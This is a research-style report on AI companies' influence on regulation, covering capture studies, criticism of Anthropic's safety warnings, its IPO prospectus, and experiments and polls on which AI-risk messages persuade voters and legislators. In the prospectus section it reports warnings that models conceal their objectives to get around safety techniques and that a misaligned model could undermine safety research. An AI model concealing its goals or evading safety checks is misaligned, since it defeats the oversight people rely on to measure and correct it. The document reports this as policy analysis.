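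Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, 10 of which were businesses.

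This is evidence against information overload, at least in written comments, and is consistent with only one expert having mentioned overload to Wei and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about information that only companies have, because a developer can describe its unreleased models in a private meeting without citing anything, and an official may have no way to check the description.

The same paper cites a study in which Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and looked at the places where agencies cited public comments. In about two-thirds of them, the agency had not changed the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court, so an agency's discussion of a company's comment is poor evidence that the company persuaded it.

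Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, took a much broader view of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, from bribery and lobbying to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

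The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Coders also found the mechanisms hard to recognise. The two people coding each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether any of these tactics affected regulation.

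Their list of 11 recurring arguments used to justify capture is more informative. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. None was a warning that AI itself is dangerous. The sample ends in March 2025, before the calls for a slowdown, but it supports the fear of Wei's interviewees that companies mostly push for weaker rules.

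### The argument that warnings serve the companies

The accusation that David Sacks made against Anthropic in 2025 concerns stricter rules. It follows an older theory of capture, which Wei and colleagues trace to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, in which established companies support demanding rules to keep new ones out. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

1. Warnings about AI make governments more likely to regulate it.
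2. Regulation burdens smaller rivals more than the leading developers.
3. The leading developers therefore gain from the warnings, so officials should distrust them.

Critics revived the charge of regulatory capture in July 2026, when employees of frontier developers asked for tools to control the pace of AI development. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it outrageous that America's two leading developers wanted constraints on the entire sector, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

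AI companies' warnings sometimes lead to rules, but not reliably. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos preceded an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, and the calls for a slowdown preceded a pledge without penalties. A company that wanted rules to shut out its competitors would have gained little by frightening the Trump administration. The warnings may have worked better in California and Brussels.

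**Do the rules burden rivals?** The laws Anthropic has supported mostly exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for example, does this with a revenue threshold of $500 million.

The exemption does not help a medium-sized rival. Suppose that complying with a law costs any covered developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue has recently run at about $68 billion a year, would spend 0.03%. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so complying with it probably costs much less. Compulsory testing before release, which Dario Amodei requested in June 2026, would cost more, and the difference between large and medium-sized developers would matter more.

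Rules can also favour one kind of business over another. In July 2026 Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including open-weight ones. Testers might reasonably be stricter with open models, because developers cannot monitor how people use them. That would help Anthropic, which sells only closed models. But Amodei opposed the rule that would have helped Anthropic most, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that a ban would not reduce the danger because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

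*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but questions whether technology companies want one to protect themselves from rivals. It says they have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing rules. It also predicts pressure from other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose work AI threatens.

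**Have the warnings harmed Anthropic?** Anthropic's openness about Mythos may have contributed to the shutdown of two of its models in June 2026. That month the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's move is weaker evidence of harm from the warnings than it may appear, because it followed Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not a request for regulation. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November is a better example, because a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not start by slowing itself down.

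None of these costs was ruinous, and some may have earned Anthropic a reputation for principle. They make it harder to dismiss the warnings as just a cheap tactic, but they don't prove that Anthropic expects no commercial benefit from the warnings.

The leading AI companies disagree about strict rules, though they should all want such rules if the rules reliably protected them. Meta's opposition is easy to explain because it released its Llama models openly. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the capture argument because OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models and could easily afford to comply. Anthropic eventually said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Since the two companies had similar interests, something else probably contributed to the difference, such as their leaders' beliefs or different judgments about which reputation would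 help their business.

The timing does not fit the theory of regulatory capture well either. Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI and rules protecting the market leader would have hurt Anthropic. OpenAI asked for licences when it led the market, as the theory predicts, but had come to oppose prior approval by 2025, when it had more competitors to keep out.

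The evidence for capture through weak rules is stronger. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and industry opposition helped remove the independent audits from SB 53. Whether this harmed the public, which is part of Wei's definition, depends on how useful the audits would have been, and studies of influence cannot settle that.

### Karpf's case against company-designed regulation

Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, objects to letting Amodei design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, more than three months before Amodei called for a slowdown.

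Karpf argues that Amodei asks the government to require what Anthropic already does, which gives it an advantage. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suspected large companies in general of the same motive. If the law copies a company's existing practices, the company avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

Most of Karpf's criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators would not be independent if Anthropic's backers paid them that much, and that if they earned a fifth of it, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

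He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has over it. Karpf wants the government to hold companies liable for harm and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already enforce the law much more aggressively.

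Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for the federal government to have the power to block releases, and he wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer. Karpf's point about money and authority is much stronger, because it applies until such a law exists. Anthropic's October arrangement with METR addressed only part of that point, because the company's promise remains voluntary.

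Companies have also faced the opposite charge, that they do too little about the dangers they describe. When Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, backed Coxon's comments, saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

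Many people also asked why the employees who signed the July letter did not simply stop work. A reasonable answer is that governments need to coordinate a global slowdown, but that answer does not apply to safety measures a company could adopt alone.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue a company if its prospectus misstates something important or leaves out something they needed to know, so a prospectus should be more carefully worded than a speech.

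The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of the same section in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

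Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Some of the other warnings are more specific:

- Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
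- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

These warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Shareholders usually sue companies for being too optimistic, so lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. Anthropic could hardly have left out this danger when its own staff were talking about it in public. Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that if the company played down the danger, Hubinger would be on record contradicting it.

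The prospectus is more useful for checking whether Anthropic told investors the same thing it told governments. It gave both the same basic warning, though in different tones. The capture charge would be much stronger if Anthropic had told governments that AI might kill everyone and told investors that AI was safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

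He also noticed that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Five weeks later Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wants all companies to slow down but won't slow down alone, which is a consistent position. But investors bought shares in a company whose core plan Amodei was asking governments to restrict.

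### How a sincere warning can serve the speaker

People choose their employers partly by what they believe. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous, and that careful people should be the ones building it, is more likely to found or join a company like Anthropic, in which case the belief came before the commercial interest. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that, similarly, companies can support academics who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view."

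Self-interest can affect which solutions a sincere person prefers. Someone who believes AI might cause a catastrophe could support a ban, public ownership, strict liability, government testing or voluntary audits. An executive who considers all of these will naturally notice the flaws in those that would destroy the company. The executive does not have to lie, or even be aware of the bias.

Commercial pressure can also delay action on a sincere belief. Amodei may be right that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone, but he could make the same argument if it were wrong, and Anthropic can always use it to justify continuing.

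Officials therefore have to judge a warning separately from the proposed remedy. Employees of a frontier developer may know more than anyone else about what its models can do, and their financial interest is a reason to check their evidence, not to ignore it. They have no such advantage in judging the remedy. Even an official who trusts Amodei completely would have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to appoint its evaluators, pay them and decide when they can be dismissed.

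## Experiments and surveys on which warnings persuade

Randomised experiments can directly test whether a message has an effect, but very few have tested messages about AI on politicians, who are much harder to recruit than members of the public.

### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, offering information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. Each email contained a story, expert information, or, for the control group, only some background on the think tank (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Each of these three types had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

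*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about the growing rivalry between the US and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The Schiffs measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, too small a difference to show that stories worked better. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states with little experience of AI policy.

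These percentages are relative. If 3 in 100 control offices had clicked, for example, a 34% increase would mean about 4 in 100.

A click shows that somebody in the office, perhaps an aide, wanted to know more, but a message that interests legislators may not persuade them. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

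The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and the sender had no AI model to sell. An email from Sam Altman might get more clicks because he is famous, or fewer because legislators would suspect his motives.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

When company chiefs signed the extinction statement in 2023, critics complained that such talk drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, and that this suited the companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint between February and June 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second.

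One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence of a reduction came from the second study, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not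 recur in the larger third study. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The complaint therefore looks wrong about individual readers, at least just after they have read a few headlines. It could still be right about governments, because a committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss biological weapons cannot also use it to discuss hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not show how such warnings affect funding and regulatory attention.

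### Jobs, children and extinction

Warnings about job losses are the best tested. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some people read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. Of those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

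| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: AI will create jobs, so promote it | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced: the future is uncertain, so promote AI and protect workers | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic: AI will destroy jobs, so protect workers | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on opinion, but it did not make people more willing to act. It also combined a warning with a promise to protect workers, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the warning alone.

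When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found a difference between the groups. Donald Trump had won the US election and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have outweighed the effect of a short text that people had read once.

People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of all participants did.

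That is a reason for caution about the one study that compared warnings about extinction directly with warnings about jobs and children. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last of the six themes, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

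This method ranks messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message may not change anyone's mind. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI risks, and they accept that extinction is one of them. Their finding that extinction warnings work badly is a little more credible because many of their allies rely on those warnings.

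Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, tested more than 1,000 political videos on survey participants between January 2025 and March 2026. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One sample script warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised a new job to everyone who lost one. This shows that an AI warning can help a party, but not that it makes voters want a particular rule.

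None of these experiments tested the argument about China on voters. The closest test was the Schiffs' emails to legislators about competition, which did no better than the emails about ethics.

### Who delivers the warning

None of the experiments isolates the effect of having a company chief deliver the warning. Battiston and colleagues attributed every statement to a fictitious politician, the Schiffs used one think tank, and Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines. So the experiments can't show whether a warning about extinction is more persuasive from Dario Amodei or from a scientist who owns no shares in an AI company.

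The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, which reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the pope said that AI must serve the human good, Hawley called it a threat, and Andreessen said it might be one of the best things people had ever made. Voters may have been choosing between the opinions rather than the speakers, so the survey doesn't show whether the speaker matters. The institute, a conservative think tank, opposes the White House's attempts to override state AI laws.

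*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. The messages promoted beneficial uses, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether warnings from scientists persuade people.

The evidence on presidents as messengers comes from tax policy. In an experiment for Politico, the median Trump supporter was willing to pay about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. Endorsements from other Republican lawmakers had a smaller effect. If endorsements work the same way on AI policy, a president can change his voters' opinions about AI as well as respond to them.

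When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, their answers included university researchers, international bodies and independent journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. People who knew little about AI were more likely to rely on AI companies. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 survey, 67% of respondents distrusted government and technology industry leaders when those leaders said AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted them.

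That question was about reassurance. People might find a company's warning more believable because it seems to go against the company's interest, or they might take it as a boast about the product. A warning may work even if people don't trust the company much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries, found that those who saw AI as risky were more likely to support regulating it, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. These are correlations, though, and the survey did not test any warnings.

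### What Americans thought in 2026

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing and just before the White House Accord. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

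*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, is the most detailed poll on support for particular rules. The institute favours regulation, and it recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join, whereas AP-NORC draws a random sample.

| Opinion | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | Labow |
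| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 61% | 52% | AI Policy Institute |
| Prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| Support a formal review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Prefer standards led by government to standards led by companies | 62% | 67% | 61% | AI Policy Institute |
| Would bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | AI Policy Institute |

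Republican and Democratic voters differed by 22 points on the speed of AI but by only a few points on most rules. Republicans supported reviews before release as much as Democrats did, though President Trump's June order had left those reviews voluntary.

Support still depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A company could therefore commission an accurate poll showing either that voters want a ban or that they reject one. The institute also overstates its results in one heading, where it reports that at least 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested, although its own figure for government-led standards is 61%.

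Opinions of AI companies have split by party. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Axios Harris poll found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of them in 2024. By 2026, Republicans had become more positive, while Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

Comparing opinion with 2023 requires a question that pollsters have repeated in the same words, and AP-NORC gives no 2023 figure for its question about speed. Blue Rose Research found 57% saying "too fast" in January 2026, but 15% chose the "not sure" option it offered, so the rise to 64% by September may come from the difference in wording.

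The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, when the chief executives also began giving their warnings. It was still 50% in June 2025, after nearly two more years of warnings. Pew's figures stop before Mythos and OpenAI's break-ins, so they don't measure whether those events changed people's minds.

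### What legislators and officials say

After their email experiment, the Schiffs surveyed state legislators. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that 129 legislators from 44 states replied. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. But only 8% of Republicans wanted the industry to regulate itself.

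The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On specific questions of ethics or security, both parties ranked academics similarly high. Republicans may therefore be more willing than Democrats to listen to a company chief, while the two parties may listen more evenly to a university scientist. But only about 2% of legislators replied, probably those most interested in AI, and they replied before the company chiefs' public warnings.

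Warnings about AI may have had little effect on local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that officials' expectations about AI did not change after ChatGPT's release. Republican officials were less supportive of regulation than Democrats.

More recent surveys are small or cover only one issue. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides polled wanted a combination of federal and state rules, which is not what the companies asking for preemption wanted. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers a March 2026 survey of 40 Ohio legislators. Most used AI in their work, but they were unsure how to regulate it or who should do so.

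### From public opinion to a president's decision

Trump refused to slow AI development even though most Americans, including most Republicans, thought it was moving too fast. He could disagree with them at little political risk partly because few people vote on the issue. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other over the past year. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. Voters can call an issue urgent when a pollster asks about it and still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

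Only 31% approved of Trump on AI, but the Democrats had not gained much from it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

A president also hears arguments that surveys leave out, from donors, generals and foreign leaders. The White House has acted against the views of cautious voters even in safely Republican states. It told Utah lawmakers that a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*. The institute's poll found Utah voters generally cautious about AI.

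Better experiments could fill part of the gap. Researchers could write four warnings, about extinction, jobs, children and China, and randomly attribute each to a company chief, a university scientist, a government official or a party leader. If 1,000 people read each of the 16 versions, 4,000 would read a warning from each messenger, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points between two messengers. Comparing these readers with a group that read nothing would show whether any of the warnings worked, and interviewing participants again months later would show whether the effect lasted.

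To learn what persuades politicians, researchers would have to test politicians and measure their decisions. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes a field experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators received research on pending proposals. In a similar experiment on AI, researchers could send some offices a briefing from a developer and others the same briefing from a university, then compare which bills the legislators sponsored and how they voted. Legislators talk to each other, so some of those without a briefing would hear about it anyway, and the experiment would tend to understate the briefing's effect.

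Nobody can run such a trial on presidents, because there is only one at a time. The nearest substitute would be to have a president's advisers write down their recommendations before and after a company briefs them. If the White House briefed some agencies a few weeks before others, in random order, researchers could also compare the two groups' recommendations before the second group was briefed. Officials would have to agree to this in advance and release the records later.
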